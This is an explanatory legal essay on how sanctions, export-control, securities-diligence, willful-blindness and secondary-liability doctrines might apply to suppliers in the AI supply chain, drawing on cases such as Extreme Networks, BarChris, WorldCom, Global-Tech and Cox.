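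The 2026 sanctions case closest to the AI supply chain involves Extreme Networks, a North Carolina company that sells AI and cloud networking equipment. In 2018 its Russian subsidiary bought a set of customer contracts, including one with MMZA, a missile maker. Almaz-Antey, a blocked state company, had owned a majority of MMZA since 2002. Extreme's American-led compliance team reviewed the purchase agreement, which named MMZA, but didn't recognize that MMZA was blocked.

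The Russian staff then put another company's name, DEMZ, on nine more orders. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026), seven of the orders still listed MMZA email addresses or its Moscow office as the destination. A regional director received reports of meetings with MMZA. Twice in 2020, when Extreme asked its distributor for the end user's website, the distributor sent MMZA's. Extreme asked about the apparent military ties, accepted the explanation that this was a mistake, and approved the orders without investigating further.

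OFAC found recklessness, actual knowledge and reason to know in Extreme's case, according to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026). It judged the case egregious but voluntarily disclosed. Nine violations at $377,700 each gave a maximum penalty of $3,399,300 and a base penalty of half that. Extreme agreed to pay $1,529,685, 10 percent below the base. Microsoft had many more violations, and its local staff used a similar trick, yet OFAC found that case non-egregious. One difference is that a supervisor at Extreme had routine reports containing the customer's real name.

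Extreme also settled a Justice Department criminal investigation for about $975,722, roughly half of which counted toward the OFAC settlement. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the department did not give Extreme the full benefit of its disclosure policy because the company came forward when press coverage was imminent. OFAC counted the same disclosure as voluntary, possibly because its definition depends on whether a government agency already knew of the conduct.

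Extreme sells equipment and subscriptions, so the case is a weak guide to how sanctions rules apply to companies that host other people's computing or train models. *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), a log of OFAC documents, lists ten enforcement releases for the year up to November 20, and none concerns a cloud host or an AI model developer.

### GVA Capital: knowing whose money it was

GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that invested in AI and robotics startups, knew that its client was the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov and that he was blocked. Its officials met him at his estate in France in 2016 to get his personal approval for investments. OFAC blocked him in April 2018. OFAC (2025) found that GVA kept managing an investment for him until May 2021 while aware of his status. GVA tried to sell interests in 2019 and again in 2020, the second time for $50 million,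 and in 2021 it planned to distribute shares worth at least $18.5 million to him, according to SteelEye's *GVA Capital Fine*.

OFAC found GVA's conduct egregious and not voluntarily disclosed, the category with the highest penalties, and in June 2025 it imposed the maximum of $215,988,868. OFAC issued this penalty as its own final decision, in a penalty notice, whereas Microsoft and Extreme had agreed to settle. Willkie (2025) breaks the total into $214,000,000 for the sanctions violations and $1,988,868 for failing to answer a subpoena properly. GVA had produced about 1,300 records only after OFAC notified it of the proposed penalty.

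For transactions this large, the maximum penalty is twice their value, so $214 million corresponds to $107 million of dealings. Microsoft's penalty was about a quarter of its sales to blocked or sanctioned customers, while GVA's was twice the value of its completed or attempted dealings. Most of that difference comes from the findings on knowledge and disclosure.

### Whether strict liability suits the party with the data

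The case for strict liability is strongest against a company that signs up the customer. The company holds the customer's name, billing address, email domain and login locations, and OFAC sees none of this information until something goes wrong. Under a knowledge standard, the company might benefit from leaving its records unconnected, as Microsoft's were. Under strict liability it is liable either way, so it has a reason to connect them. When a digital-asset company settled 65,942 apparent violations for $7.59 million, OFAC told online businesses to use all available location information, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 Million Penalty Shows Sanctions Dangers for Emerging Technology Companies*.

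The objection to liability without knowledge is that a company can also avoid liability by refusing everyone who looks risky, such as all customers with Russian names or all new companies in Malaysia. This harms those customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often it happens.

OFAC's penalty schedule gives services the strongest incentive to refuse small accounts. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for twenty months brings in $400. If the subscriber is blocked and OFAC finds out first, the scheduled amount is $1,000 per payment, or $20,000. A service that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit earns $40 from the account, so it would lose money on average if more than one in 500 such subscribers led to that penalty. With ten published cases in a year, the real risk is far smaller, but the service gives up only $40 in profit by refusing.

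If the service finds the blocked subscriber itself and reports the payments first, the base penalty falls to half their value, or $200. OFAC also says it will consider an effective compliance program favorably, although it promises no safe harbor. The objection is therefore weaker for a company that can audit its own accounts, because auditing is cheaper than refusing customers. It is stronger for a chip seller whose products pass through several resellers, or a developer that has published its weights. Neither can easily discover a blocked user afterwards, so neither can count on the lower penalty, and their surest way to avoid liability is not to sell or publish at all.

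## Securities law: a diligence defense that differs by role

A supplier can avoid strict liability by refusing to sell. Under US securities law, most of the people behind a sale can also avoid liability by proving that they investigated first. A company that offers securities to the US public must generally file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business and finances to investors. Company officers supply the facts, lawyers draft the text, and an accounting firm audits the figures. Underwriters, the investment banks that sell the securities, question the company before putting their names on the document.

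Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a falsehood important enough to matter to investors. They can sue everyone who signed the statement, every director, every underwriter, and every accountant or other professional who consented to be named as having certified part of it. Buyers don't have to prove that any of them knew of the error or was careless.

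The issuer, meaning the company whose securities are for sale, has no diligence defense. The law firm Simpson Thacher describes the issuer's liability as potentially "virtually absolute", since even an innocent misstatement is enough. The other defendants can avoid liability, but they carry the burden of proof. The underwriter in a Section 11 case therefore has to show that it investigated, whereas in an export case that depends on knowledge, BIS has to show that the company was aware of a high probability.

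### Two tests within one document

What a defendant must prove depends on whether an expert, such as an auditor, certified the false part. If no expert did, the defendant must show that he investigated reasonably, and that he then believed the part was true and had reasonable ground to believe it. If an expert did, the other defendants don't need to have investigated, and must show only that they did not believe the part was false and had no reasonable ground to believe it was. The expert must show that it reasonably investigated the part it certified, and is not liable as an expert for the rest.

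If a prospectus misstates both last year's audited profits and the company's own count of unfilled orders, a director who investigated neither figure may be excused for the profits but not for the orders. The auditor is responsible only for the profit figure.

Reasonableness is judged by what a "prudent man" would do in managing his own property. This amounts to a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant. Defendants who fail to meet it are jointly and severally liable, so a buyer can collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that defendant may then seek contributions from the others. In 1995, Congress changed the rule for outside directors, who now generally pay only a share matching their responsibility unless they knew of the falsehood. An underwriter's liability is normally capped at the total price of the securities it sold to the public.

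### BarChris: eight underwriters, nine directors and an auditor

BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961. It filed for bankruptcy in October 1962, after the industry had built too many alleys and customers had fallen behind on their payments. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), Judge Edward McLean of the federal trial court in Manhattan found several serious errors in the prospectus. BarChris had reported $6,905,000 of unfilled orders, an overstatement of about $4,490,000. It also had not disclosed how its officers would spend roughly a third of the money from the bonds, including about $1 million on old debts.

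McLean then considered the defendants one by one:

| Defendant | What the defendant knew or did | Defense for the audited 1960 figures | Defense for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo, Vitolo, Pugliese and Kircher, senior officers | Knew the important facts | Failed | Failed |
| Trilling, controller | Knew the accounts; left the rest to others | Failed | Failed |
| Birnbaum, in-house lawyer | Kept the minutes; made no investigation | Succeeded | Failed |
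| Auslander and Rose, new outside directors | Made general inquiries, then trusted the officers | Succeeded | Failed |
| Grant, outside lawyer and director | Drafted the document; didn't check key records | Succeeded | Failed |
| Drexel, lead underwriter | Asked good questions; verified almost nothing | Succeeded | Failed |
| Seven other underwriters | Relied on Drexel | Succeeded | Failed |
| Peat Marwick, auditor | Audited the 1960 accounts and briefly reviewed later events | Failed | Not responsible |

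Trilling and Birnbaum show how much access to the accounts matters. BarChris hired both men in October 1960, and neither had much power there. Trilling couldn't rely on the audit because he worked with the company's books and knew that Russo had temporarily inflated its cash balance. Birnbaum could rely on it because he had no personal knowledge of the accounts. Kircher, the treasurer, argued that the facts were all in the books and that the lawyers and auditors should have found them. McLean answered that a man who knew the facts could not shut his eyes to them and rely on the experts.

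McLean considered Grant honest but held that, as the main drafter, he owed a fuller investigation than other directors. Grant had copied large passages from earlier prospectuses and never discovered that the business had since deteriorated. He also had not read the contracts behind the order figure. McLean expected a lawyer to check what he easily could, but not to perform an audit. Auslander had been a director for one month and never saw the final document, but McLean held that being new did not excuse him from investigating.

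Drexel and its lawyers asked about the right things: overdue customers, loans from officers, and alleys built without a buyer. Kircher gave them false or misleading answers. The lawyer sent to inspect the company's records spent one day there, and the only "major contract" he could remember seeing was an insurance policy. McLean reasoned that company officers have an interest in persuading an underwriter to sell their securities, so making the underwriter liable gives investors no extra protection if it may take the officers' word. This is also the best reason to expect an AI company to verify what its customers or suppliers tell it.

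Berardi, Peat Marwick's senior accountant on the job, never realized that "Heavenly Lanes", which BarChris had booked as sold, was the same alley as "Capitol", which BarChris was operating, although a ledger card carried both names. His later review took 20½ hours and skipped steps in his firm's written program. McLean held him only to the standards of the accounting profession.

### WorldCom: when an audit stops being enough

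Defendants can rely on audited figures only if they had no reason to doubt them. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, sold bonds in May 2000 and May 2001 and later corrected its accounts by about $76 billion. In 2001 its executives had hidden some of the cost of using other companies' lines by recording it as investment. The banks that underwrote the bonds asked the court to rule for them without a trial, because WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the annual accounts. In *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), Judge Denise Cote, of the same Manhattan court, largely refused, writing that reliance on an audit "may not be blind".

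The investors' red flag was WorldCom's ratio of line costs to revenue, which they calculated was much lower than those of AT&T and Sprint, its closest competitors. The banks replied that these figures were public, that nobody else had seen fraud in them, and that only "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem should count. Cote rejected these arguments and left it to a jury to decide whether the ratio would have led a prudent person to ask questions. But she ruled that the chief executive's personal finances were not a red flag. The banks knew he had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, which gave him a motive to inflate the share price, but they had no reason to think he would commit fraud.

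The first-quarter figures in each offering were unaudited. Andersen had given the banks comfort letters, which report on a limited review, and the banks argued that the letters should protect them as an audit would. Cote held that an accountant's work counts as expert opinion under Section 11 only if it is an audit opinion included in the registration statement with the accountant's consent. For everything else, the banks had to show that they had investigated for themselves.

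Her ruling also describes a case about the software company Toolworks, in which underwriters responded well after discovering a memorandum that revealed a backdated sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts, and checked the accounting method with other firms. An appeals court found this investigation of the audited figures reasonable. The underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had found the memorandum and done nothing more.

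No jury decided whether WorldCom's banks had been diligent. According to The New York Sun's *Jury Is Chosen in Case Against WorldCom Auditor*, the banks settled for more than $6 billion and a dozen former directors for $24.75 million. Andersen, which had audited the accounts, agreed to pay $65 million, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. That was about 1 percent of the banks' total, but Andersen had shrunk greatly by then. Settlements under joint liability are a poor measure of fault because plaintiffs pursue the defendants who can pay.

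### Fraud and control

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, applies to far more statements than Section 11 but is much harder on plaintiffs, who must prove that the defendant intended to deceive or was at least reckless. WorldCom's investors sued Andersen over its audits under both laws. Under Section 11, Andersen would have had to prove that it had worked carefully, whereas under Rule 10b-5 the investors would have had to prove its auditors' intent or recklessness.

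In a fraud suit against an auditor, a "red flag" is a fact that would alert a reasonable person to wrongdoing, whereas under Section 11 it is anything that undermines confidence in the figures, including an honest mistake. A company that borrows a list of red flags from one field of law therefore has to check what the list was meant to detect.

Rule 10b-5 also reaches fewer contributors. The Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. Investors therefore usually can't sue an adviser as the maker of a false statement the adviser helped draft, though later case law allows claims against someone who knowingly spreads it.

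Control-person liability instead depends on a relationship with the wrongdoer. Under the *Securities Act of 1933*, anyone who controls a party liable under Section 11 is liable to the same extent, unless the controller did not know the relevant facts and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed. A similar rule covers fraud and excuses a controller who acted in good faith and didn't induce the violation. Control generally means the power to direct a company's management and policies. Firm F's hidden parent has that power, but the data center renting chips to F lacks it, since it can end the rental but can't run F's business.

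### Who would play each part in an AI supply chain

Legal scholars call auditors and underwriters gatekeepers because they can often stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) applies the idea to firms that test, audit or certify AI systems. It builds on Reinier Kraakman's account of gatekeepers as private enforcers, and on a debate between John Coffee and Frank Partnoy about how strict gatekeepers' liability should be.

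To see how the roles might carry over, suppose F publishes a description of its loan-pricing model, saying that the model is accurate for all groups of borrowers and that an outside evaluator tested it. F is the closest match for the issuer. It wrote the description, holds the training data and test results, and earns the license fees, so strict liability for its own claims seems fair. The developer would be the issuer of its own statements about the original model. If F copied the developer's test results into its description, it would be making Grant's mistake, since further training may have made those results out of date.

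Only some hosts fit the role of underwriter. A cloud marketplace that selects models, brands them and takes a share of the price stakes its reputation on a product it could have refused. A site that lets anyone upload files neither selects models nor vouches for them. The lender could also fill the role, because it can demand F's test data and refuse the license, while the borrowers can do neither. Courts give a similar reason for expecting so much of underwriters, who can investigate on behalf of people who cannot.

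An outside evaluator that agrees to be named would be the expert. It would be responsible for its own tests but not for F's other claims, and the lender could rely on those tests until borrowers' complaints gave it reason to doubt them. If the evaluator had only a few days with the model and no access to the training data, its work would be more like a comfort letter than an audit, and under Cote's reasoning the lender would still have to investigate.

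Section 11's list includes no one equivalent to the compute provider. The closest party in BarChris is Talcott, a finance company that bought BarChris's customer debts. Talcott was not a defendant, even though it had sent BarChris notices about overdue customers. Section 11 assigns responsibility to people who stand behind a document, not to everyone who knows something about the business. It therefore gives no reason to blame the compute provider for F's pricing errors, although the provider may still have export duties of its own.

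The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a Senate bill, would create a similar defense for AI providers. They would be liable when their tools are used to violate securities law, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent it. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) calls this a clumsy way of assigning blame that targets companies with deep pockets. An article in the NYU Journal of Law & Business suggests that Section 11's negligence standard seems better suited to AI harms than a test of intent, but warns that liability for unforeseeable behavior would discourage innovation. The bill's standard would also be harder to meet than Section 11's, because an AI provider would have to anticipate what its customers will do, whereas Drexel could have checked BarChris's existing contracts.

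Another proposal would let developers obtain an optional safety certification and use it as evidence of reasonable care if sued for negligence. MeriTalk quotes one advocate, Freedman, as saying it would show the developer "met a standard of care". Under Section 11, an auditor's approval can protect directors and underwriters but never the issuer. The certificate, by contrast, would protect the developer, which is the party most like the issuer and has the most influence over what a certifier sees.

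### Where the analogy fails

The defendants in BarChris all answered for the same document. An AI model usually comes with a technical description, a safety policy, license terms and marketing, often from different companies. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, review it annually, and publish material changes within 30 days. They must also issue a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, according to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). A court could hold a developer to these documents, but holding the developer jointly liable for a fine-tuner's description it had never seen would be harder.

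The expert's role is even harder to carry over to AI. An auditor works with settled concepts and professional standards, and McLean could measure Berardi against them. Langenbucher points out that researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and that the laws are vague and changing. New evaluation firms also have little reputation to lose, so they may do better by pleasing clients than by being strict. She concludes that strict liability for such firms would be a mistake because they might respond with excessive, wasteful checks. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) similarly warns that few people would audit AI if the legal burden were too heavy, and suggests exemptions or insurance.

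Langenbucher's best evidence comes from medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved its quality system for the European market. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, and left liability to national law. German courts held that TÜV could rely on the manufacturer's documents, while French courts found TÜV negligent. The French result is closer to BarChris. The implant litigation shows that a certifier's duty to verify can remain uncertain even for a physical product whose composition a laboratory could test.

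Langenbucher proposes an alternative to strict liability in which evaluators publish their general testing methods and issue short certificates or scores for individual systems. Evaluators would have to follow accreditation and independence rules, and each client would need a body like a company's audit committee to oversee the evaluators' work. These measures directly address the missing standards and weak reputations, but they leave open who would compensate the borrowers if a certificate is wrong.

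Timing is also a problem. Under Section 11, the truth of a statement and each defendant's belief about it are judged as of the date that part of the document took effect, but a developer can change a model on its own servers every week. Securities law faced a similar problem with shelf registration, which lets an established company register securities once and sell them in stages, sometimes choosing an underwriter within hours. Coffee and Partnoy questioned whether underwriters could still investigate properly at that speed, and Donald Langevoort, another law professor, saw a strong case for excusing underwriters who failed to inquire, unless they were reckless. The SEC kept the standard and told underwriters to study likely clients continuously, before any sale. A cloud marketplace could likewise study developers continuously and treat every major model update as a new offering.

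That approach doesn't work for open-weight models, which have no closing date. Once the weights are public, the developer has no later sale to refuse. Buyers generally can't sue under Section 11 more than three years after the public offering, so a similar time limit for AI could run out before anyone discovered the harm. Section 11 also caps recovery at the offering price, which would be zero for a free model. And F's borrowers didn't buy the model. Negligence law may serve them better, though it has often denied compensation for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should allow such claims when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

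One provision of Section 11 does carry over to open weights. A bank that becomes an underwriter after the registration statement has taken effect is judged as of the day it joined. Under the same rule, a marketplace that began selling an old open-weight model today would have to take account of every failure reported since the model's release, even though the developer could not have known of them on publication day.

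## Willful blindness, and the limits of liability for knowing supply

An underwriter that avoids the facts loses a Section 11 case. When a rule instead requires the prosecutor or plaintiff to prove knowledge, courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so that a company cannot escape liability by taking care to learn nothing. Courts are much more reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's wrong merely because the supplier knew about it.

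### A hidden compartment and a copied deep fryer

Jewell and a friend testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave his name only as Ray, offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused, testifying that "it didn't sound right to me", but Jewell took the job. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a federal drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found nothing. At trial he admitted seeing "a void" in the trunk that he did not investigate.

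In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld a drug conviction by nine votes to four. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Judge James Browning reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things of which they are less than certain, and that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. If the law required certainty, drug couriers could avoid conviction by truthfully testifying that they had never looked. Jewell did search, but that didn't help him because he didn't check the place where the marijuana was hidden. A reseller that checks Firm F's name against a government list but doesn't open F's ownership papers is in a similar position.

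Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also worried that jurors might convict Jewell because a reasonable man would have searched the car better, which would turn a crime of knowledge into one of negligence. *Deliberate Ignorance*, the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, meets both objections. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if he actually believed there were no drugs, or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish".

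The Supreme Court extended willful blindness to civil law in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha had hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer, and he missed SEB's patent.

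Patent law makes a company liable if it "actively induces" someone else to infringe, and the Court held that this requires knowledge of the infringement. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. The lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and a company can disregard one without making any effort to stay ignorant. Under his test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

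Pentalpha lost under this stricter test too. Its research had shown that SEB's fryer was a valuable product, which suggested that Pentalpha expected the fryer to be patented. Its chief executive held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet Pentalpha had copied a foreign model. Alito found the silence toward the lawyer "even more telling" because he could see no reason for it except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

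Kennedy, by then a justice, was the only dissenter. He thought a jury could have inferred actual knowledge from the same facts, so he considered the new doctrine unnecessary. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, since that may depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant. Alito's second requirement partly addresses this concern, because it excludes steps taken to protect customers' privacy rather than to avoid learning.

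### The patent test beside the export test

The first requirement is almost the same in the export rules. Both tests concern what the defendant actually thought, however careless it was.

The EAR does not include the second requirement, and willful avoidance is only one way to prove awareness under it. A reseller that reads a warning and carries on can therefore have knowledge under the EAR, even though it has not avoided any information.

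The EAR's definition also covers events that will probably happen. The *Model Penal Code* limits its high-probability test to existing facts, not the results of a defendant's conduct, because those still lie in the future. Alito likewise wrote of a probability that a fact "exists". Under the EAR, a reseller has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that F will pass the chips on to a forbidden user next year.

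An honest belief that the fact is false is a defense under the *Model Penal Code* and the Ninth Circuit's instruction, but neither Alito's two requirements nor the EAR's definition mentions it. An exporter could still argue that nobody is aware of a high probability of something he believes to be untrue. Kennedy thought a person could see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none.

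Applied to F's reseller, the two tests treat the same evidence differently:

| Evidence | *Global-Tech* | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| A manager emails a colleague that F is "probably a front for someone in Shenzhen", then signs the contract | Shows belief but no step to avoid learning; a jury might still infer actual knowledge | Conscious disregard, so probably knowledge |
| The same manager then tells staff not to ask F for ownership papers | Meets both requirements | Willful avoidance, so knowledge |
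| The reseller hires a screening firm but withholds F's Shenzhen invoices | Probably meets both, as in Pentalpha's case | Probably knowledge |
| The reseller has a policy of never asking any customer about ownership, and nobody suspected F | A step to avoid learning, but no belief about F | Disputed; BIS could argue that the policy itself shows awareness |
| Busy staff forget the ownership check and notice nothing odd | Fails both | Not knowledge, though a license may still have been necessary |

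Skipped checks are the most ambiguous evidence. The reseller's failure to check F's ownership looks deliberate if it checks every other customer and skipped F after an employee had raised a doubt, but careless if it never checks anyone because checks cost money. Alito's treatment of the lawyer suggests telling these cases apart by looking for an innocent reason for the omission and seeing whether it fits how the company treated other customers.

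### Three suppliers that knew

A company may not be liable even if it admits it knew. In the export and sanctions cases, the government accuses a supplier of breaking a rule itself. Victims often sue instead under secondary liability, which can make someone who helps another person commit a wrong liable for that wrong. The Supreme Court has held in three recent cases that knowingly supplying the wrongdoer is not, on its own, enough to make a supplier liable in this way.

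On New Year's Day 2017, an attacker acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a U.S. law that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), even though Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities.

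Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts weigh the help and the state of mind together, so the less help a defendant gave, the more culpable its state of mind must have been. These companies had given ISIS the same service as billions of other users. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the attacker had ever used them. Thomas compared the companies to telephone providers, which would not normally be said to aid drug deals that customers arrange by phone. The companies' recommendation algorithms did not change this, because they appeared to match any content to any interested user in the same way.

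The older case that Congress had told courts to follow was very different. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar and helped turn his stolen goods into usable money. A court held her liable for a killing during one of his burglaries, although she was not present, because her work served all of them.

The family mostly faulted the companies for failing to act. Thomas found that communications companies have no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they use the service illegally. But he allowed that a supplier might be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group foreseeably leads to an attack. He cited Direct Sales, a drug distributor that mailed an illegal operation far more morphine than normal. A platform that deliberately promoted one terrorist group's content might also be liable.

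*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) involved a more dangerous product and a more selective complaint. A 2005 law protects the gun industry from most lawsuits over crimes that others commit with its products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), it does not apply if a manufacturer knowingly broke a gun-sales law and the violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that manufacturers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. According to Just Security, Mexico alleged that the manufacturers received information from the US firearms agency tracing most of the guns recovered at crime scenes.

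The Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it (quoted in SCOTUSblog). But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. It accused the whole industry of helping an unknown number of unnamed dealers, and such a broad claim required evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" help. Kagan added that it was far from clear whether selling to known rogue dealers could ever, by itself, count as aiding and abetting (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

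Neither set of plaintiffs could connect what the company knew to a particular wrong. The record companies that sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, came much closer. During 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally, each with the internet address of the account. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended in termination. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement over the two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

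An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable. It held that Cox knew of specific repeat infringers and kept them as customers to protect its revenue. In March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Thomas, writing for seven, held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Neither applied to Cox, because it had discouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

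The idea of inducement comes from *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had effectively shut down. They had built no filters, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. The Court inferred an unlawful purpose from these facts together, but warned that a lack of filters would not have been enough alone.

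Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only that Cox should win. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability, and she accepted that intent can sometimes be inferred from knowledge, when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain. She excused Cox because a notice identified a connection, not a person. The infringer in a family home might be anyone in the household, or a neighbor with the password. Cox also served university housing, hospitals and smaller internet providers, where thousands of people might share a connection.

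Ochoa, a copyright law professor, thinks the two concurring justices had the better approach. He points out that a shop has no further dealings with a buyer after selling a video recorder, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can end it after learning what a particular user is doing. Thomas's opinion does not address this difference, although it matters to any AI company that can cut off a customer.

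### What this means for cloud computing and model access

A company that sells cloud computing, or access to a general-purpose model, knows that some of its customers are criminals. Under the reasoning in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, that general knowledge does not make the company an accomplice to their frauds. *Cox* goes further in copyright. Under that decision, a compute provider probably does not commit contributory infringement by continuing to rent chips to a customer after receiving detailed notices that the customer is training a model on pirated books. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible consequences for generative AI services, although the case involved only internet access.

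The concurring justices' approach would protect such a provider less, because a corporate customer with a signed contract and 1,000 chips is easier to identify than the users of a household's Wi-Fi. A provider that received specific notices might well know who the infringer is.

The protection also weakens as the service becomes less general. *Taamneh* depended on relationships that were "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". That describes a provider's relationship with a customer who signs up on a website with a credit card. It fits less well if the provider's engineers spend weeks adapting a model for a customer whose purpose they suspect, or if a developer removes a safety filter at the customer's request. A fine-tuner that sells a model good for little except reproducing one film studio's characters could be supplying a tailored service, and one that advertises a model as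 a way to avoid paying for music would risk a claim of inducement.

A language model is also harder to describe as passive infrastructure than a recommendation algorithm. It composes a new answer to each request, and the developer may have trained it to refuse some requests. A plaintiff could argue that the developer contributed to the wrong more directly than Twitter did, or even committed it. Direct copyright infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so *Cox* would be no defense to a claim that the developer itself copied the work.

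*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, a separate copyright rule that applies, regardless of knowledge, to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court had rejected that claim because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. AI companies often charge by use, so they may earn more as a customer infringes more. That alone is unlikely to be enough to make them vicariously liable. The appeals court also discounted evidence that frequent infringers paid Cox extra for heavy data use, because the record companies had not shown that anyone paid more in order to infringe.

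Lower courts are still working out how far the ruling extends. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a similar judgment against another internet provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it. Ochoa reports that one court had already distinguished *Cox* on grounds he considered tenuous.

### Rules with their own knowledge test

None of these rulings decides what a supplier must know under export controls. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpreted laws that use the words "aid" and "abet", which courts give their traditional meaning. In *Cox* the justices had no text to interpret, because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Thomas was unwilling to extend liability beyond what Congress had written.

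Export rules and sanctions forbid the supplier's own act. Under General Prohibition Ten, for example, BIS does not have to show that a bank wanted the original exporter to succeed. A compute provider with a record like Cox's might escape liability for its customers' copyright infringement. But if it had received thousands of notices that particular accounts belonged to restricted companies, terminated 32 of them, and kept the rest for their revenue, BIS would call its conduct conscious disregard, and OFAC would probably call it reckless.

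The opinions support this distinction. In a footnote to *Taamneh*, Thomas observed that legislatures that wanted platforms to remove content had apparently imposed that duty by statute. Jackson, who joined his opinion, wrote separately that its common-law principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts".

Congress can also relax the knowledge requirement for a single element of the test. One exception in the gun law covers a manufacturer or seller that aids an illegal sale "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer may not own a gun. A careless mistake about the buyer could meet that standard, but the plaintiff must still prove aiding and abetting, the requirement on which Mexico's suit failed.

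The trademark rule on supplier liability is less secure. Since 1982 the Supreme Court has held suppliers responsible if they continue to supply someone who they know, or have "reason to know", is infringing a trademark. This standard is close to the one the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*, but it requires less knowledge. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge it because judges created it. A company that uses the trademark cases as a guide to AI liability should check whether the standard still applies.

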